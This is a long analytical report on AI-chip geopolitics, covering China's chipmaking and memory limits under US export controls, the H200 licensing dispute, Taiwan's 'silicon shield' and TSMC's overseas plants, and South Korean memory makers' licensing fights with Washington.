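Chinese companies have taken much of the domestic AI chip market from Nvidia, which claims to have had 95% of it before the American controls. In 2025 Nvidia's share was 55%, and Chinese companies sold 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips bought in the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, which cites the research firm IDC. In the first half of 2026, IDC put Nvidia's share at 34%, with 678,000 chips to Huawei's 572,000, as Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) reports. These figures imply a total market of about 2 million chips, of which Chinese firms probably sold a little over 60%, since AMD sells few in China.

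Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that the investment firm Bernstein projected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 8% in 2026. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* gives a similar figure for Nvidia and AMD together. IDC's count makes both forecasts unlikely, because even if Nvidia sold nothing after June, its share would fall to 10% only if China bought 4.8 million chips in the second half of the year.

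Huawei's AI chips are well behind Nvidia's. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Nvidia's B300, already on sale, is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

The third meaning of self-sufficiency is the strictest, and it matters most for whether a foreign government can put pressure on China. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About a third of them use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before an American ban or smuggled in afterwards. Huawei's Chinese factories also rely on foreign machines, which need spare parts. Buying an Ascend still counts fully towards the first meaning of self-sufficiency, even if the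 chip contains South Korean memory and a processor from Taiwan.

### Designs and factories

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the first stage of a request, when the model reads the user's question. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for training models and writing answers. Both have a lower TPP (the performance score used in US export rules) than Huawei's previous best chip, the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, McGuire (2025) interpreted the lower scores as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling.

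The size of the silicon supports his view, though it also makes Huawei's choice look sensible. The 910C joins two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each.

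Epoch illustrates the effect with a 137-square-millimetre phone chip that has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield formula gives about 18% for a 910C die and 35% for a 950 die. More of the smaller 950 dies also fit on a wafer, so one wafer would produce about 7 complete 910Cs or 25 of the 950s. Together, the 950s would have more than twice the computing power of the 910Cs.

Huawei plans to catch up by connecting many chips. The company says it will ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch considers connecting chips Huawei's strongest area, but warns that distant chips in such a system share links that can become congested. It also notes that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge the system.

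In the longer term, Huawei wants to stack processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It claims a 54% gain in transistor density on a phone chip this year, but the first Ascend chip to use the technique is not due until 2030. Stacking also worsens the yield problem. At the defect rate above, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies.

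Cambricon, the best-known Chinese rival to Huawei in AI chips, reportedly has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. JP Morgan analysts expected it to get 300,000 to 350,000 from SMIC, according to 3DTested (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of its chips fail to meet specification.

SMIC makes most of these processors. At the end of September 2026 it reported a total capacity of about 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month, equivalent to roughly 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. Very little of that capacity can make AI processors. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China's output at 7 nanometres and below was under 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, in February, and that Beijing wanted 100,000 within one to two years. Patel and colleagues had put SMIC's advanced capacity at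 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. The two figures may differ because one is output and the other is capacity.

SMIC's newest process, N+3, is also less advanced than people sometimes claim. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a dismantled Huawei phone, classes it as an improved 7-nanometre process. Epoch finds that N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates, as reported by Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes.

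### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part of a Chinese accelerator. On 2 December 2024, Washington announced a ban on selling advanced HBM to China, but it did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in those weeks, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total stockpile at 13 million. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

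CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the most likely replacement for foreign suppliers. It made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in nine months, but from ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) finds that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, an advanced type, to Chinese chip designers and reportedly plans limited production by the end of the year. Its yield is 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and in tests the samples performed more like the previous generation.

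Huawei says the 950 series uses HBM of its own design, but has not said who makes it. Epoch doubts that the 950PR has HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM, so Epoch thinks it is more like LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. This would explain why Huawei gave the chip the task that depends least on fast memory.

Prices also point to a shortage. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026) reports that Huawei has raised its reference price for the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50% above its offers less than two months earlier, and attributes the increase to the cost of HBM. Epoch had assumed a price of about $20,000. At the new price, the 950DT costs nearly as much as a B300, which Epoch estimates at roughly $40,000, but has about a seventh of the peak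 speed and half the memory bandwidth.

### Machines and software

China has no domestic lithography machine that can replace the ones SMIC uses for advanced chips. In September 2024 its industry ministry promoted a Chinese machine with a resolution of 65 nanometres, while ASML's best non-EUV machines, an older type, reach 38. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch expects China to produce advanced lithography machines only after 2030. Without them, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older ASML equipment, which adds cost and defects. Even Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst who is optimistic about Chinese AI, told Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

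China is stronger in equipment other than lithography. Naura sells etching and deposition machines, and in March 2026 it unveiled one for bonding stacked chips. According to Epoch, the export controls don't cover most of the foreign tools for this kind of bonding. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half. Chinese factories have also bought a lot of foreign equipment in advance of controls. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, the fourth-largest sum in the world. They add that Japanese and Dutch controls often come six months after American ones or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to order. Lithography is the limit in equipment for now, but after a complete cutoff the limit would probably be spare parts and repairs.

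Users have improved Nvidia's software, CUDA, for many years, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. McGuire reports that DeepSeek researchers found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 77% implied by its specifications. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. Global Times notes that vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, now supports DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Ascend systems. Huawei has published much of CANN's code so that others can improve it.

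### How much computing power China makes in a year

The estimate below is for Huawei in 2026. The wafer supply figure comes from Nikkei, and the one-quarter share for the Ascend 950 is an assumption. The other figures come from Epoch or follow from its assumptions.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for the Ascend 950 | 20,000 a month × 12 × ¼ | 60,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | × 143 | 8.6 million |
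| Working dies | × 35% | 3.0 million |
| Processors, two dies each | ÷ 2 | 1.5 million |
| Processors that survive packaging | × 80% | 1.2 million |
| Processors with memory available | 750,000 with slower memory, 240,000 with Chinese HBM, 80,000 with smuggled HBM | 1.07 million |
| Computing power of the 950s | × 0.505 H100e | 540,000 H100e |
| Older 910Cs with foreign HBM | 430,000 × 0.77 H100e | 330,000 H100e |
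| Huawei's total | | 870,000 H100e |

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make chips with a total of 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips with a total of 23 million H100e. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch's range. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's output, which would make the national total about 1.1 million H100e, or just under 5% of Nvidia's.

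Memory is narrowly the limit in this calculation. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's capacity limits China more immediately than its ability to design chips. Capacity would also be a tighter limit than memory if Nikkei's wafer figure is correct and yields are a little worse. At a yield of 20%, the same wafers would give Huawei fewer than 700,000 of the 950s, far fewer than the available memory would support. Huawei's phone chips use the same wafers. Making 40 million of them a year at a 70% yield would take over 10,000 wafers a month, more than half of Nikkei's total. With the larger capacity that Patel and colleagues expected, the factories could supply far more processors than there is memory for. Better evidence on SMIC's advanced output would settle whether memory or capacity is the tighter limit.

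Without foreign memory, Huawei would lose the 910Cs and the 950s with smuggled HBM, leaving about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. This may be too high, because it includes 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM that, according to Tom's Hardware, nobody was yet making in volume in November. Without those chips, the total is about 380,000 H100e.

Epoch expects Chinese HBM to improve quickly. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from under 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, 18 times as many Chinese wafers would go to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make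 12 to 18 million H100e, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### The H20 and the H200

Washington began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but relented that summer. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Chinese shipments of rare earths depended on the sales, according to Patel and colleagues. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

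McGuire thought this refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, it succeeded on 8 December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan entered the United States on the way to China and were subject to a 25% US tariff.

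Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then limited the imports. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers for training models, fewer than 200,000 in total, and should run the models on Chinese chips. By early November several internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The H200s in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in the year.

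This weakens McGuire's explanation, because Beijing kept refusing after it was offered a much better chip. A policy of protecting Chinese suppliers fits the facts better, since it allows Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei and its rivals. Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier.

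On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to two events of the preceding days: the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, and the American rule on remote access.

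Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 100,000 H200s, so the quarter's sales cannot account for most of the stock in Hong Kong. The halt may have changed little in practice. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the Georgetown analyst Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt. Nvidia also still has large orders from China for weaker chips. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

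### Do export controls hold China back or build up its chipmakers?

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers need more computing power than they can get, that Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap, and that the controls are the reason. The evidence for the first claim is good. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports. Epoch's output estimate supports the second claim, as does McGuire's finding that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

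The best evidence that the controls are the cause comes from Patel and colleagues, who calculated in September 2025 that SMIC's processors would be enough for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei could buy HBM freely, but that Chinese HBM would support only about 300,000. They add that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines. But they also predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it smuggled in memory. Epoch now expects nearly twice as many, half of them 950PRs, which Huawei probably designed to work without HBM. The controls have reduced China's output a lot, but less than their supporters expected.

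Opponents of the controls argue that they push Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers, that these sales pay for research, and that the industry this builds will outlast the controls. Huang said in 2025 that export restrictions had given Chinese firms more energy and government support, according to *Pembatasan Cip AS Tak Bendung Kemajuan AI Tiongkok* (2026). In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026) describes a "virtuous cycle" of sales and research.

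Market share is shifting to Chinese chipmakers, and Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The evidence for the claim about research is weaker. SMIC spent $258 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, and a year at that rate would be about a sixth of what TSMC spent in 2024. CXMT's profits come more from the worldwide memory shortage than from American policy.

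The long-run claim depends mostly on software. Epoch thinks Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips will find and fix the chips' faults, much as Nvidia's customers did for CUDA, but it says this process is only beginning. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that a performance gap caused by export controls lasts long. It also cites an estimate that Huawei's output will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, which suggests the gap in total output, at least, is growing.

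The export controls include two kinds of ban with different effects, though both sides often treat them as one policy. A ban on selling finished chips gives Chinese designers more customers, while a ban on HBM and chipmaking machines limits how many chips they can make. With both in force, extra demand raises prices more than output, as happened with the 950DT. Huawei profits from this, but its customers get less computing power for their money. Selling China machines and HBM but no finished chips would help Chinese suppliers most, and Washington has not done that.

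It is also unclear how much US export controls protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, since Beijing has kept out chips that American officials had approved. Chinese analysts cited by Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. If they are right, the controls did not create the protected market, and lifting them would not return it to Nvidia.

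A few findings over the next two years would help to decide between the two accounts.

| Finding | If controls mainly hold China back | If controls mainly build up its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's in 2027, once the HBM stockpile is gone | Falls to 1–2% | Stays near 4% or rises |
| CXMT's HBM yield | Stays far below SK hynix's 70% | Approaches it, with large volumes |
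| Chips used to train the best Chinese models | Still mostly Nvidia | Mostly Chinese |
| Ascend orders if Beijing admits the H200s | Hardly change, because buyers want every chip they can get | Drop sharply |

A study described by the Indian Express already offers some evidence on the third row. It found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Ordinary memory is a useful comparison for the wider question of what drives substitution, because American rules let Chinese companies buy it from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The Chinese company CXMT still grew to 9.5% of the world market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. State support and a large home market were apparently enough to build a Chinese competitor without a ban on the foreign product.

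## Indispensable suppliers: Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

CXMT grew in a market where Korean and American companies were free to sell. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hope no similar competitor will emerge for the products their own companies make best. Japanese officials call their goal "indispensability", which means being a supplier others cannot do without, and Taiwan and South Korea have much the same goal.

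An indispensable supplier gives other countries a reason to care about its output, but not an obligation to defend it. They can defend the supplier, move its factories elsewhere, or settle quickly with whoever ends up controlling them. The United States has promised to help defend Japan and South Korea, in treaties of 1960 and 1953 respectively. It ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, and the American law that replaced it provides for arms sales but does not commit the United States to fight.

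The output also belongs to companies, which have their own shareholders and customers. A government that wants to use memory chips or photoresist as leverage has to persuade or compel the firms that make them, and sometimes the firms do the bargaining themselves.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a book of that name in 2001, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The argument has four premises:

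1. A Chinese attack would stop Taiwan's chip production.
2. The stoppage would hurt China enough to affect Beijing's decision.
3. The stoppage would hurt the United States enough that Washington would help to defend the island.
4. Beijing believes that Washington would help.

An attack would almost certainly stop production. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. But Beijing has options short of an attack. If China's coast guard began inspecting ships bound for Taiwan and let most of them through, the factories might never stop, and the threat of losing their chips would not deter Beijing.

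The damage to China is less certain. Chinese factories buy many older chips from Taiwan, and a stoppage would hurt them. But American export controls already prevent TSMC from making advanced AI processors for Chinese customers, so China would lose less than it would have in 2019, and probably less than the United States. The controls that hold back Chinese AI have therefore weakened this part of the shield.

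It is also hard to say how much chips add to the American commitment to Taiwan. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island in 1996, when TSMC was nine years old and well behind the leading edge. The United States has more to lose now that it depends on Taiwanese chips, but a war would destroy the supply it was fighting to protect. An American president who cared mainly about chips might press Taipei to make a deal with Beijing.

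As for what Beijing believes, the absence of an attack tells us little. China did not invade in the decades before TSMC mattered either.

In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, the US-based scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, perhaps with a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. They wanted to convince Beijing that it would gain nothing from the plants. They also suggested plans to evacuate skilled engineers. They offered this as a substitute for relying on the threat of an American war with China, which they thought was becoming less credible.

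Taiwanese officials objected to the idea of blowing up TSMC's plants if China invaded. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that this was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment and materials. After Seth Moulton, an American congressman, raised the possibility in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities.

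Chen's reply seems right. If the plants would stop anyway, blowing them up would add little to China's losses and much to Taiwan's, since the Taiwanese would have to live with the damage. The threat would also not deter a government that wants the island for political reasons and would take it without the factories. There are less destructive ways to deny China the plants. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely.

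### What TSMC may take abroad

The shield depends on where the factories are, and TSMC is building many outside Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first Arizona plant is increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits. As of July 2026, TSMC planned to move machines into the second plant in the last quarter of the year and into the third in September 2027, and it was preparing the site of a fourth.

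TSMC does not publish output for each site, but when it announced the Arizona project in 2020, it planned 20,000 wafers a month. That is 240,000 a year, or about 1.4% of the roughly 17 million 12-inch wafers that all its factories can process annually. Arizona's share of leading-edge output is several times larger because most of TSMC's capacity is for older processes.

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the yield at the company's first US plant was no worse than at its flagship site in Taiwan, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, a Russian summary of a Reuters report. TSMC has added $100 billion to its earlier $165 billion pledge, and the project now includes 12 facilities and a research centre. Huang expects shortages of construction workers and infrastructure to slow the project.

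Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, is confident that American chipmaking capacity will never match the island's. He was responding to President Trump's claim that the United States could take half of the global chip market. ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports that Kung pointed to 16 plants TSMC plans in Taiwan, while Huang mentioned 13 under construction. Neither figure is much higher than the 12 facilities in Arizona, so Kung's confidence is justified mainly by the many factories Taiwan already has.

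Taipei also limits what TSMC may take abroad. Its list of protected "core key technologies", published in December 2023, includes manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, and taking them abroad without permission can be a crime. The government reviews large investments abroad, and legislators strengthened its power to refuse them in 2025. Officials have long described the working rule as "N-1", under which a process used abroad must be at least one generation behind the newest one in Taiwan. In late 2025 a senior official at the National Science and Technology Council described a stricter version, "N-2".

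TSMC's newest process is 2-nanometre. Under N-1 it could use its 3-nanometre process abroad today, but under N-2 it could use only the 5-nanometre family, which includes the 4-nanometre chips it makes in Arizona. TSMC plans 3-nanometre production in its second Arizona plant and in Japan, so a strict N-2 rule would delay both until a newer process was running in Taiwan.

So far the rule has mostly matched what TSMC wants. Huang says that the most advanced processes will always start in Taiwan and move abroad later. This makes commercial sense, because the engineers who develop a process work near the factory that first runs it. Since the rule and TSMC's plans have rarely conflicted, nobody knows whether Taipei would refuse the company something it wanted. The government holds a veto and owns about 6% of TSMC, but Kung said he trusted its chairman, C.C. Wei, to handle negotiations with the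 Americans.

### The US–Taiwan trade terms of 2026

On 15 January 2026 the two sides signed a trade deal through the unofficial bodies that they use in place of embassies. IT-Online's *US, Taiwan sign new semiconductor deal* (2026) lists the main terms:

- The "reciprocal" tariff, which the United States charged on most Taiwanese goods, would total no more than 15%. It had been 20%.
- Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
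- Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment.
- Companies building American chip plants would get duty-free import quotas under any future chip tariff.

The $250 billion includes $100 billion that TSMC had already promised in 2025, according to Hunnicutt's *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*. Under the chip quotas, a company may import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying the tariff while it builds. Once it has finished, the multiple falls to 1.5.

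A company with plans for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If it then used its whole quota, it would supply American customers with 50,000 wafers a month, 40% of them from its American plants. To sell more in the United States without paying extra, it would have to build more there. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to the United States, a different and much more ambitious target. He also said companies that did not build in America would probably face a 100% tariff.

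Taiwan's gain on ordinary goods lasted about a month. In February, the US Supreme Court struck down several tariffs, including the one Taiwan had just negotiated down. Washington replaced it with a temporary 10% tariff due to expire on 24 July. Shu (2026), in *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains*, notes that Taiwan's own tariff changes for American cars were then still stuck in its legislature. A new 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese goods followed on the day the old one ended. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said this rate was not final because it depended on an American investigation into alleged excess capacity (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026).

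The chip quotas could be worth more, but only if Washington imposes a broad chip tariff. In June Cheng told the Americans that Taiwan wanted to settle its quotas and exemptions before then, and said of the tariff, "the later the better", according to the Central News Agency's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). Jo's *Build in US or pay* (2026) reports that the Trump administration revived its tariff threat in September. Taiwan promised investment partly in return for relief from a tariff that Washington had not yet imposed.

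Rao (2026) notes in *US, Taiwan agree trade deal in boost to semiconductor industry* that the agreement came a month after the largest American arms deal with Taiwan. Both deals suggest closer relations, though nobody has published evidence that one was made in exchange for the other.

### A tenth, a third or half abroad

A simple example can illustrate how much the shield would weaken if TSMC moved more production out of Taiwan. Suppose the world makes 100 units of leading-edge chips a month and American customers buy 75 of them, about their share of TSMC's revenue. Suppose too that all the factories outside Taiwan are in the United States, that a war stops every factory in Taiwan, and that Washington reserves all the remaining chips for American customers.

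| Share of output made abroad | Chips American customers still get | Their loss | Loss for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 of 75 | 87% | 100% |
| A third | 33 of 75 | 56% | 100% |
| Half | 50 of 75 | 33% | 100% |

With a tenth of capacity abroad, the shield is nearly intact. The American armed forces could probably get the chips they need, but companies that buy AI processors would lose almost all new supply. With a third abroad, the United States could protect its most important uses and keep adding some data-centre capacity, so the chip argument for going to war becomes much weaker. This is close to TSMC's plan. Wei said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona once the project was complete. With half abroad, which is Trump's target for American production, a war would still cause a severe shortage, but an American government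 might choose to endure it. The case for defending Taiwan would then depend on other things, such as the security of Japan.

If Washington keeps the output of the factories in Arizona, Japanese, South Korean and European buyers would still lose as much in a war, so their interest in peace stays as strong as before. China's direct loss would hardly change either, because it would mostly lose older chips.

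The table is too optimistic if packaging stays in Taiwan. In July, TSMC had only begun preparing the site of its packaging plant in Arizona. If Arizona's wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging, having a third of output abroad would provide American buyers with almost no AI processors in a war. The factories abroad would also lose the engineers in Taiwan who develop new processes, although they could keep running existing ones.

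Akira Amari, a former Japanese industry minister who shaped Japan's chip policy, says that the concentration of factories in Taiwan is a risk for the whole world and that TSMC plants elsewhere can help to deter China. In *Former minister talks Takaichi, Taiwan* (Chen, 2026), he reasons that China could paralyse the supply chain if it controlled both the island and TSMC. Plants abroad would reduce what Beijing could gain by taking the island, whereas the silicon shield is meant to increase what it would lose. Amari's argument also suits Japan, which wants some of the plants.

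### South Korea's scarce memory and its Chinese factories

South Korea's large share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should give Seoul a lot of influence over Washington in a shortage. But Samsung and SK hynix also use American machines to make large amounts of ordinary memory in China, and they need Washington's permission to bring more of those machines into the country.

Seoul got its best terms in 2023, when Washington gave Samsung and SK hynix indefinite permission to import American tools for their plants in China. The American rules of October 2022 would have deprived those plants of equipment once a temporary exemption ran out. Washington granted the permission by extending the companies' status as "validated end users", which spares a buyer from applying for each shipment. Bloomberg's *US Chip Battle With China Catches South Korea in the Crossfire* reports that the South Korean government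 gave some of the credit to President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had promised investment and sung "American Pie" at the White House. Bloomberg also thought that the Americans wanted to keep their big technology companies supplied with memory. If so, South Korea's position in the memory market also helped.

The permission lasted about two years. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department gave notice that it would end in 120 days. The department planned to license what Samsung and SK Hynix needed to keep their existing plants in China running, but not to expand the plants or upgrade their technology, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr. Washington then granted licences for 2026 alone, and the companies will learn each year whether they will be renewed, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*.

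The memory shortage seems to have protected the Korean companies' existing plants in China, because closing them would have hurt American buyers too, but it did not lead to permission to expand. Yearly licences also give the US government a chance to ask for concessions every autumn.

### The Dalian dispute

SK hynix bought a plant in Dalian, in north-eastern China, from Intel in a $9 billion deal in 2020. The plant makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, which data centres use for storage. The company quickly put up the shell of a second factory there, but the American rules of 2022 made it risky to fill. In 2026 it wanted to install machines in the shell, arguing that the extra revenue would help pay for two NAND plants that its American subsidiary, Solidigm, would build in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion.

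Almost everything known about the negotiations comes from Reuters, which relied on unnamed sources. The Korea Times published its main report, from early November, as *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). According to the report, Solidigm executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. At a late October meeting, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler maintained that the United States would not allow more American tools to expand or upgrade the plant. The department had not formally refused a licence.

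On 4 December officials in New York announced that Solidigm had dropped the project. According to a later Reuters report, carried by The Jakarta Post as *SK Hynix drops plans for $45b chip factory in New York* (2026), the licences had still not been granted that day. The public statements support some parts of this account better than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| SK hynix was looking for ways to expand Solidigm | Its regulatory filing of 29 October, which adds that it had decided nothing |
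| Kessler opposed tools for expansion | One unnamed person, though the department announced the same policy in August 2025 |
| Solidigm withdrew from New York | The state governor's office and the county executive, on the record |
| The missing licences caused the withdrawal | Unnamed sources, and a strong hint from the governor's office |
| Weak NAND demand contributed | One unnamed person, supported by published prices |

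WAMC's *Solidigm won’t build chip plant Near Utica* (2026) reports that Solidigm has given no reason for its decision. The office of Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. Anthony Picente, the county executive, said the company could not get all the pieces in place in time.

Time may have mattered as much as the licences. A federal tax credit covers 35% of eligible costs for new chip plants, but only if construction starts by the end of December 2026. On $45 billion, Solidigm stood to lose up to about $16 billion by missing that deadline, so the Commerce Department could stop the deal by delaying a licence rather than refusing it. The market was also weakening. NAND prices fell in November after a rally of about a year, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. On 23 October, six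 weeks before the withdrawal, SK hynix had suspended plans to list Solidigm's shares.

The companies and Washington also disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK hynix argued that it would only equip a room that already existed, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). That is a weak argument, because equipping the empty room would raise the plant's output. Kessler's position followed the policy his department had announced a year before, and SK hynix was offering a factory in return for an exception.

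Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington burdens the companies whose investment it needs. He notes that the state-run *Global Times* quickly used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. The failure of the New York project gives his argument some support, since Washington lost a $45 billion investment it had wanted. But SK hynix lost too, and it still needs a licence for 2027 to maintain its existing plant, which the two sides were still negotiating in early November.

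HBM played no visible part in the dispute. SK hynix had less leverage in NAND, which has more suppliers, including China's Yangtze Memory, and was falling in price. Using its leverage in HBM would have meant threatening supplies to American customers, chiefly NVIDIA, which pay it extremely well. The South Korean government could have made that threat instead, but doing so would have risked the country's exports and its alliance with the United States for one factory in China. Published accounts describe company executives negotiating with American officials, with Seoul in the background.

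### Japan's doctrine of indispensability

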